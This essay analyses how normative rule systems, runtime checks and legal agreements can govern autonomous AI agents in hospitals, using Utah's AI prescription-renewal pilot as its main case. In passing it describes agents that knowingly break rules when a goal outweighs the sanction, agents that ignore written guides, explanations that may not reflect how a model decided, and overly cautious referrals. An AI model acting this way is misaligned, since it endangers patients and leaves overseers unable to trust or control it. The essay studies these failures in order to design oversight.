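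Vázquez-Salceda's fallback for conditions that take a lot of computing to check is to check them at random or at quiet times. This is reasonable only if a violation can safely go undetected for a while. One of his norms forbids a patient to be on the waiting lists of two hospitals, and comparing the lists every night would probably be enough. A nightly check of organ quality would be useless, because surgeons might already have transplanted the organ. If such a check is too slow to run for every organ, the hospital should simplify the condition, for example by having the coordinator sign a form that the software can look up.

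### Duties are harder to enforce than bans

Blocking actions can't make an agent fulfil a duty, just as access control can't make a nurse open the donor form. When AgenticRei permits an action that carries a duty, such as notifying the security chief after installing software, it registers the duty before returning the result. This guarantees that the duty exists, but AgenticRei can't make the agent fulfil it. Instead, it tracks the deadline and alerts someone if the agent misses it.

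*Deontic Policies for Runtime Governance of Agentic AI Systems* describes a plan to have the recipient's system issue a signed receipt for each notification. A receipt would be better evidence than the agent's own report that it had met its duty to notify, but it wouldn't make an agent send the notification.

A designer can sometimes enforce a duty by banning the next step until the duty is done. The hospital ought to test every organ, and the organ-quality rule enforces this indirectly by forbidding the allocator to assign an untested one. This works because the hospital wants the assignment to go ahead. It wouldn't help with the six-hour rule, because an idle allocator isn't attempting any action that the software could block.

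The system can carry out simple duties itself. For example, if an agent must log each access to a record, the database can write the log entry automatically. But choosing who receives a donor heart takes judgement, so the system can't easily take over that duty.

SLEEC@run.time goes further and orders the robot to act, which works only because the robot's software gives those orders priority over its own plans. An institution like CARREL can't override the plans of agents that belong to other hospitals.

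An early warning is probably the most useful measure for the six-hour rule. A timer that alerts a human coordinator after four hours leaves time to find a recipient, whereas one that goes off after six only records the failure.

An agent with a duty to punish violations may neglect that duty. *An Agent-Centric Perspective on Norm Enforcement and Sanctions* (Yan, Nardin and colleagues, 2024) gives an example with two agents, Alice and Bob. Alice must complete a task within three seconds or face a fine. If she fails, Bob must impose the fine within two seconds or be removed from the system. The example assumes that the environment can carry out the removal. Otherwise, it would need a third agent to remove Bob, and perhaps a fourth to watch the third. *Linking sanctions to norms in practice* also discusses rules that require agents to punish those who fail to punish others, but these rules need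 enforcement too. The need for further enforcers ends only where software can impose the penalty directly or a person reliably does so. Enforcement failed at this point in the Norwegian hospital trusts, which hardly ever checked their access logs.

### When the checker fails

AgenticRei refuses an action if the rule engine crashes or takes too long to respond, or if no rule covers the request. This is the usual choice in computer security, and it suits many hospital tasks. For example, if the engine fails while an agent is exporting patient data, the export can wait.

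Other actions can't wait. If the engine times out when an agent tries to look up a patient's allergies before an emergency operation, or to page the resuscitation team, refusing the action could do more harm than the violation the rule was meant to prevent. Refusing any action that no rule covers is also risky in medicine, where unforeseen situations are common and some are emergencies. If every agent in a hospital depends on one engine, a single fault could stop them all.

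Always allowing actions when the engine fails would be no better, because an attacker could get round every rule by overloading the engine, and an agent could delete records during an outage.

A hospital should instead choose the default for each action by comparing the harm from a wrong refusal with the harm from a wrong approval:

| Action | If the checker fails | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Export patient data | Refuse | A delay seldom harms anyone, and nobody can take back leaked data |
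| Call for emergency help | Allow and log | A false alarm costs much less than a missed emergency |
| Read a patient's allergies | Allow for staff treating the patient, log and review | The treatment may depend on it |
| Assign an organ | Hold and alert the coordinator | Either error could kill a patient |

Allowing staff to read the allergies works like break-the-glass access, so someone has to review the log. The option in the last row works only if a coordinator is available at any hour. Whichever default the hospital chooses, the software should tell a person about every refusal that affects a patient's care. AgenticRei sends its refusal message to the agent, which might not pass it on.

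A refusal can harm a patient even when the checker works properly. In the 79 simulated runs with no permitted route to the goal, the software correctly let the mission fail. In a hospital, the mission might be to deliver a drug, and the patient would still need it. After a refusal, the task should therefore go to someone with the authority to find another way.

### Sanctions on software

Vázquez-Salceda lists fines, expulsion and loss of reputation as possible sanctions. These deter people because people want to keep their money, jobs and reputation. An agent has no such wishes unless a programmer gives it goals that a sanction can affect.

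Alechina and colleagues describe "norm-aware" agents, written in the programming language N-2APL, that weigh norms and sanctions against their goals before choosing a plan. Such an agent will break a norm and accept the sanction if complying would make an important goal impossible.

An agent will then break a rule when it values the result more than avoiding the sanction. That may be fine for late paperwork, because a hospital might well prefer a late form to a late operation. It is dangerous for the organ-quality rule, since an agent that valued a quick assignment highly enough would assign an untested organ and accept the sanction. The hospital should block violations of a rule like that.

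Fines and expulsion are even weaker penalties for language models. A warning about fines may change what a model does, as any text in its prompt may, but the model has no money to pay them. If the hospital expels the agent, the supplier can start an identical copy under another name. Informing the transplant organisation's board could still work, because the board can put pressure on the people who run the agent.

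Yan and colleagues use a kind of sanction that suits software better. Their case study is a laboratory plant that fills bottles with yogurt, where agents control the valves and filling stations. The "sanctions" for filling a bottle wrongly include these:

- The valve's agent has to adjust its estimate of how fast the liquid flows.
- After three violations in a row, the valve has to clean itself.
- After five in a row, the plant stops sending orders to that filling station and calls a person to repair it.

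A hospital could respond to a clinical agent's violations in steps. After one violation, it might correct the instructions or data that caused the error. After several, it might require a person to approve each action, and after more, it might withdraw the agent's access. These measures are corrections more than punishments, and they work whether or not the agent dislikes them.

Yan and colleagues implemented the example in software but had not yet tried it on the real plant. They also left out the component that would check whether sanctions improve behaviour. A hospital would need that component because a corrected instruction may have no effect on a language model or cause a different error.

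Withdrawing an agent's access can also harm patients. The yogurt plant can send its bottles to another filling station, but a ward that loses its triage agent at night needs a nurse who is free to take over.

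## What does this work offer to the governance of autonomous agents?

A hospital that lets an agent act without supervision needs limits on the agent's authority, a person accountable for its actions, a way to change its rules, and a record of which rule applied. Normative systems help most with the limits and the record. They can also state who is accountable and who may change a rule, but an institution still has to give those people the time and power to act. The closest real test is in Utah, where an agent has handled prescription renewal requests since early 2026 under a written agreement with the state.

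Prohibitions enforced by an external check can limit any action that software recognises. AgenticRei's log is a good model for recording decisions, since it identifies the rule applied and the version of the policy. However, *Deontic Policies for Runtime Governance of Agentic AI Systems* says that each entry lists only the names of the facts a rule used, without their values. An entry might show that a decision depended on a potassium test without giving the result. To replay the decision, the hospital would also have to store the request, which means keeping more patient data.

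### Who owes an account to whom

One review of 217 articles on the accountability of non-governmental organisations found 113 concepts of it. Cranefield and Oren (2026), in *Designing for Accountable Agents*, cite this count and look for what definitions from several fields have in common. They find that accountability is a relation in which one party owes another an account of how it handled a particular responsibility, and the second party can demand a justification and impose consequences.

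The process has three phases. The party that acted reports what it did, the two sides discuss the report, and the receiver reaches a judgment. The four possible remedies are punishment, correcting the error, paying compensation, and making sure the error doesn't happen again.

Suppose a hospital buys an agent from a vendor to handle prescription renewals. The agent renews lisinopril, a blood-pressure drug that can raise potassium levels, for a patient whose blood test is overdue. A clinician reviews and approves the renewal. A week later, the patient is in the emergency department with dangerously high potassium.

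| Who owes the account | To whom | For what | Likely remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent | Clinician | The facts and rule behind the renewal | Correct the prescription |
| Clinician | Hospital | Approving it | Training, or a clearer review screen |
| Vendor | Hospital | Software that let an overdue test pass | A fix and a share of the compensation |
| Hospital | Patient | The harm, and the decision to use the agent | Treatment, compensation and a changed procedure |

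When the hospital calls the vendor to account, the vendor hands over the log, which shows that the agent asked the patient about recent blood tests and accepted the answer "yes". The hospital asks why the agent didn't check the laboratory's records, and the vendor replies that the hospital never connected them. The hospital and the vendor might then split the cost, connect the records and forbid renewals without a recent blood test result.

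A directed norm could have settled much of this argument in advance:

```
c(vendor, hospital, lab_records_connected, check_potassium_before_renewal)
```

The vendor is obliged to do the check only once the hospital has connected the records. Writing this condition down would probably have made someone ask whose job connecting them was.

Cranefield and Oren want agents to take part in this process themselves. An agent would decide what information to keep in case someone asks, give an account when called on, and demand accounts from other agents. They present this as a research agenda rather than a finished system. They also expect a rational agent to put more effort into goals it is accountable for, to avoid sanctions. Like other sanctions, this incentive suits an agent with programmed goals better than a language model. A language model's explanation is also generated text, which may not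 match how the model reached its decision. In the lisinopril case, the clinician should rely on the log, and the hospital should pursue the vendor.

### Policy Cards

A hospital also needs a place to record all this. *Policy Cards* (Mavračić, 2025) proposes a structured file for each deployed agent. Each rule specifies a subject, an action, a resource and a condition, and either allows the action, denies it or requires escalation. The file also lists duties, the events to log, how long to keep the logs, and the laws and standards that each part is meant to satisfy.

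The health-care example is a clinical triage agent. Its card forbids the agent to diagnose and requires it to escalate some cases to a clinician. In simplified form, the ban might look like this:

```
subject:    triage_agent
action:     issue_diagnosis
resource:   patient_case
condition:  always
effect:     deny
```

The card can also contain exceptions, each of which must carry a justification, the approver's identity and an expiry time. In the triage example, the exception lasts 12 hours and needs the approval of two people, which is stricter than break-the-glass access, where one clinician is enough. Two-person approval would be far too slow for a cardiac arrest, but it suits a less urgent problem, such as a night shift so short of staff that the hospital wants the agent to do more until morning.

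Mavračić supplies a validator that checks whether a card is complete and consistent, and rejects, for example, a card whose logs would expire before their next review. But the schema printed in the paper accepts any text as a condition, so a misspelt or meaningless condition could pass. The checks described in the paper also don't cover conflicts between rules, so a card could deny an action in one line and allow it in another. Tools such as LEGOS-SLEEC already find such conflicts, and combining one with the validator would be an obvious next step.

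The paper contributes a format, a validator, mappings to regulatory frameworks and worked examples, but no hospital trial. Validating the triage card shows that the file is well formed, but not that an agent will obey it. Mavračić describes the card as sitting with the agent and guiding it, but agents in *BABA-Bench* often read their guide and still broke it, so a hospital would have to connect the card to an external check.

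### Limits that loosen without a decision

*Deontic Policies for Runtime Governance of Agentic AI Systems* uses reports from financial services to describe a failure called authority creep. A company introduces an agent to support human decisions, and over time staff remove confirmation steps and raise thresholds. The agent ends up with the authority of a high-risk system but the oversight of a cautious pilot project, without anyone having decided that it should. When someone challenges one of its decisions, no team can establish who authorized the action, because the product team owns the model, the engineers own the infrastructure and the compliance team owns the policy.

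The same could easily happen on a ward. A physician who reviews every renewal may start to skip the simple ones during a busy winter and never go back to them.

The remedy is to make each limit an explicit rule that only a named authority can change. In AgenticRei, even the statement that one rule outranks another is a separate object that a higher authority can govern. Vázquez-Salceda's notation can express the same idea for the review of renewals:

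```
FORBIDDEN((vendor DO reduce(review))
  IF NOT(medical_director DONE approve(reduction)))
```

Software can enforce this rule because reducing the review means changing a setting, and each change leaves a record with a name on it. An expiry date also helps, since a limit relaxed for a month returns to normal unless somebody acts.

This protects the written limit, but people can still become less strict in applying it. A physician who approves 200 renewals an hour still counts as reviewing all of them. A hospital could check for this by timing reviews or by inserting a few renewals with known errors.

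The agent itself can also change. In a commentary quoted in TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*, the health-law scholar Michelle Mello warns that a vendor may make significant changes to a system already in use without the scrutiny it received at the start. A rule could tie the agent's authority to a particular version of the model, so that each major update needs fresh approval.

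### The law in late 2026

The EU regulates medical AI mostly as a product. The AI Act classes a system as high-risk if it is a safety component of certain regulated products, and the European Commission's *AI Act* page gives robot-assisted surgery as an example. Amendments in 2026 postponed the main duties. The dates come from the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), an official timeline last updated in October 2026, and from Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026):

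- Since 2 August 2026, users must be told when they are dealing with an AI system.
- From 2 December 2027, the high-risk rules apply to the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, which include triage of emergency patients.
- From 2 August 2028, they apply to AI in regulated products, including medical devices.

According to FEDIL, the Luxembourg industry federation, the duties for high-risk systems include risk management, technical documentation, automatic logging and human oversight. Mondaq's *EU AI Act News* reports that the full set applies directly to medical devices. These duties resemble the four needs of a hospital fairly closely. Technical standards are supposed to spell out how to meet them, but by October 2026 only one of the standards for high-risk systems, on quality management, had appeared. Researchers on normative systems could still influence the remaining standards, for example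 by arguing that a log should identify the rule and its version.

A high-risk system already on the market before the date that applies to it falls under the Act only if its design later changes significantly. Separate provisions apply to public authorities. Vendors update agents every few months, so a lot will depend on which changes count as significant.

In the United States, a clinical agent must also comply with rules about who may practise medicine, which are mainly set by the states. About 40 states have passed laws on how far providers can use AI in clinical care, according to Holland & Knight's *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots* (2026). Federal law still requires prescriptions for certain drugs, restricts how controlled substances are prescribed, and gives the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authority over medical devices. HIPAA still applies to patient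 data.

According to KUER's *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026), an Associated Press report, state and federal laws technically don't allow AI to prescribe, but Utah waived the requirements and the FDA has signalled that it doesn't plan to intervene. Utah can waive only its own rules, so Utah's pilot depends partly on federal restraint, which could end without any change in the law. Arizona, Delaware and Texas run similar programmes for testing new technology, and the law firm Hooper Lundy considers the oversight of clinical AI in those states unsettled.

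### Utah's prescription agent

Utah's first agreement is with Doctronic, a health technology company. A patient verifies their identity and photographs the pill bottle or its label. The agent checks a national prescription database and asks about symptoms, side effects, other drugs, allergies and recent laboratory tests. It then sends a renewal to the pharmacy or passes the case to a physician. The parties signed the agreement in October 2025, and the pilot became public in January 2026.

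The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), which kept the word "draft" in its title after signing, contains about ten pages of conditions on the agent's work. Most of them translate easily into norms:

| Condition | Kind of norm | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Renew an existing prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days | Permission | Whether the original prescription still suits the patient |
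| Use only the 192 listed drugs | Prohibition | Very little |
| Start no new treatment and change none | Prohibition | Very little |
| Allow a limited number of renewals without a visit to a clinician | Prohibition | The number for each drug |
| Pass complex or conflicting cases to a physician | Obligation | What counts as complex, and how soon the physician must answer |
| Log every decision point | Obligation | Whether the log identifies the version of the rules |
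| Tell the user that they are dealing with AI and how to complain | Obligation | Very little |

The exercise reveals omissions such as the missing deadline. The listed drugs include apixaban and rivaroxaban, which prevent blood clots, and a patient who runs out of either can't safely wait a week for a physician's reply. A SLEEC rule has an obvious place for a time limit, so its absence would be hard to overlook.

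The drug list also shows why explicit definitions matter, since software would follow the list regardless of how people had described its purpose. *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah*, in Becker's Hospital Review, reports that the pilot excludes "pain management drugs", but the list includes ibuprofen, naproxen and celecoxib for pain. State officials describe the pilot as limited to specific chronic conditions, yet the agent is allowed to renew benzonatate for a cough and ondansetron for nausea.

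The state's waiver is easier to understand as a directed norm. The Division of Professional Licensing, which can act against people who practise without a licence, promises not to enforce certain laws while Doctronic keeps to the agreement:

```
a(doctronic, division, terms_kept, renew)
```

The formula shows that only the Division is bound. A pharmacist can still send a renewal to a physician, an injured patient can still sue, and federal agencies have promised nothing. If `terms_kept` is read literally, one late monthly report would end the protection for every renewal. But another clause lets the Office ask for a plan to fix the problem first, and about three months into the pilot, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* page described Doctronic's reports as in "substantial compliance". A program would need a definition of that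 phrase, though people can apply it without one.

The waiver does more than permit the agent to act. It also gives the agent's output legal effect, so that a pharmacist may treat the output as a valid prescription. None of the three basic kinds of norm describes this effect well, so notation can't fully capture what the waiver does.

#### From full review to samples

Doctronic's authority grows in three phases. For the first 250 patients, a physician reviews each renewal before it goes to the pharmacy. For the next 1,000, a physician reviews it afterwards. After that, physicians review 5–10% of renewals each month.

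Becker's describes the first threshold as 250 prescriptions in each class of medication. The drug list has nine classes, so this would make the threshold 2,250 prescriptions instead of 250 patients. The difference matters for safety because if physicians found no serious errors among 250 patients, the true rate of such errors could still be as high as about 1.2% (at 95% confidence).

The agreement also lists what to measure in each phase, such as how often physicians agree with the agent, but it sets no pass mark. Officials have since said in the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) that Doctronic must demonstrate consistent safety before it can move to the next phase, but they didn't give a number either.

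According to TechTarget, the agent recommended renewal in 72% of cases over the first five months and passed 28% to a physician. Physicians agreed with 91% of the recommended renewals and wanted more information about the other 9%, or about 65 of every 1,000 requests. If the agent performed the same way in the final phase, a 5–10% sample would include only three to seven of those 65, and only after the prescriptions had gone out. These recommendations weren't necessarily mistakes, and Doctronic's earlier analysis rated the risk in such disagreements as minor to moderate at most. Physicians also considered 31% of the agent's referrals overly cautious.

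Utah's newer agreements are better drafted. According to Holland & Knight, Nolla Health's agent, which began prescribing acne creams in October 2026, can advance only if physicians agree with at least 95% of its prescriptions and it misses no case it should have stopped. Doctronic's 91% would fall short of the 95% threshold, though the two measures may not be identical.

Nolla's agent writes first-time prescriptions, which Doctronic's agreement forbids. A named office approved this in a public document within nine months of the first pilot, with a narrower list of drugs and a higher bar. That makes it an explicit decision, though one open to disagreement, rather than authority creep.

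#### Who answers, and who can change the rules

The agreement makes Doctronic fully responsible for monitoring the agent and leaves an injured patient's legal remedies intact. The company has malpractice insurance that holds the agent to a physician's standard, according to Becker's. Mello still finds Doctronic's accountability for injuries murky. The Division will not enforce certain rules against a clinician whose only role in a renewal is as the named prescriber. In the final phase, a prescription could therefore name a prescriber who never saw it and would not have to answer to the licensing authority for it.

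The agreement is unclear about who can change the safety protocol. One clause lets the Office's director amend the protocol in writing after consulting the Division. Another forbids any change to the agreement or its attachments, which include the protocol, without a document signed by both parties. A lawyer would probably apply the more specific clause, which lets the director act alone. But the Office can't grant a waiver without the agency that regulates the profession, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*. The director may therefore be able to loosen a safeguard with fewer signatures than it took to create it.

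Doctronic's protocol also provides for regular updates to the agent's guidelines and safety parameters. An update could change the agent's behavior even if the agreement stays the same.

The state did not consult its medical licensing board, which learned of the agreement only after the fact (Utah Medical Licensing Board, 2026). In April 2026, 11 of the board's 14 members asked for the pilot's immediate suspension. Officials refused, noting that a physician still reviewed every renewal and that the board's role is advisory. HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor's Visit In One State* (2026) reports that officials later dropped two drugs from the list and that Nolla met the board before its own pilot began. A physician chosen by the board now oversees the review of Nolla's prescriptions. A formal check of the Doctronic agreement would not have found the failure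 to consult the board, because the agreement did not specify whom the state should consult before signing.

### Objections to governing by explicit rules

Rules cover only the cases their writers foresaw, so the usual solution is to add a general rule for everything else. Doctronic's agreement, for example, sends any case outside established guidelines to a physician. This works well when the agent can tell that a case is unusual. However, physicians wanted more information about 9% of the renewals, and the agent had already judged those cases to be routine. A general rule therefore depends on the agent's ability to recognise its own limits, which the hospital has to keep testing with human review.

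Another objection is that experts can't write enough rules. The Doctronic agreement limits renewals "by medication", which could require a separate limit for each of 192 drugs, as well as rules about which blood tests each one needs. Experts could instead write rules for whole classes, as in AgenticRei, where a single ban on health records covers every type of record. But the classes have to suit the rule. Doctronic's list puts doxazosin, which treats high blood pressure as well as enlarged prostates, under "Men's Health", and bladder drugs that men also take under "Women's Health". A rule that used these classes to decide which questions to ask would ask many patients the wrong ones. Somebody would have to build better classes first, although other hospitals could then reuse them.

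A hospital can also write only a few formal rules, which need to state precisely what the agent must never do, when it must stop and who may change its limits. It can leave much of the clinical detail to guidelines and physicians. The Utah agreement takes roughly this approach, which is probably the most practical one as long as physicians actually review the cases that matter.

The most serious objection is that formal compliance can pass for good care. The licensing board argues that a renewal requires a fresh clinical judgement about doses, side effects and whether the drug still works. The agreement itself comes close to treating adherence to a procedure as care. Utah's telehealth law requires providers to document a patient's relevant history and symptoms, and under the agreement Doctronic's agent meets this duty if it follows the workflow in the company's proposal. An agent could therefore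 comply in full by asking every question, even if it accepted a wrong answer about a blood test.

The pilot's main measure, physician agreement, has a similar weakness. Physicians judged whether a renewal was appropriate from the information the agent had gathered, so their agreement can't show much about what the agent failed to ask. Access to the patient's existing health record would help, and the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) considers whether to make it a condition of the pilot.

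In defence of the pilot, human care is not always better. Doctronic points out in its proposal that clinicians often renew prescriptions without contact with the patient, and that a patient who can't get a renewal may stop taking the drug. A fair comparison would therefore be with ordinary renewals, including those that come late or never. About three months in, the state had no reports of serious safety incidents but also no robust evidence of benefit. To find out whether the agent provides good care, the state would have to track patient outcomes, such as hospital admissions and missed medication, and compare them with those of similar patients who renew through a clinic.
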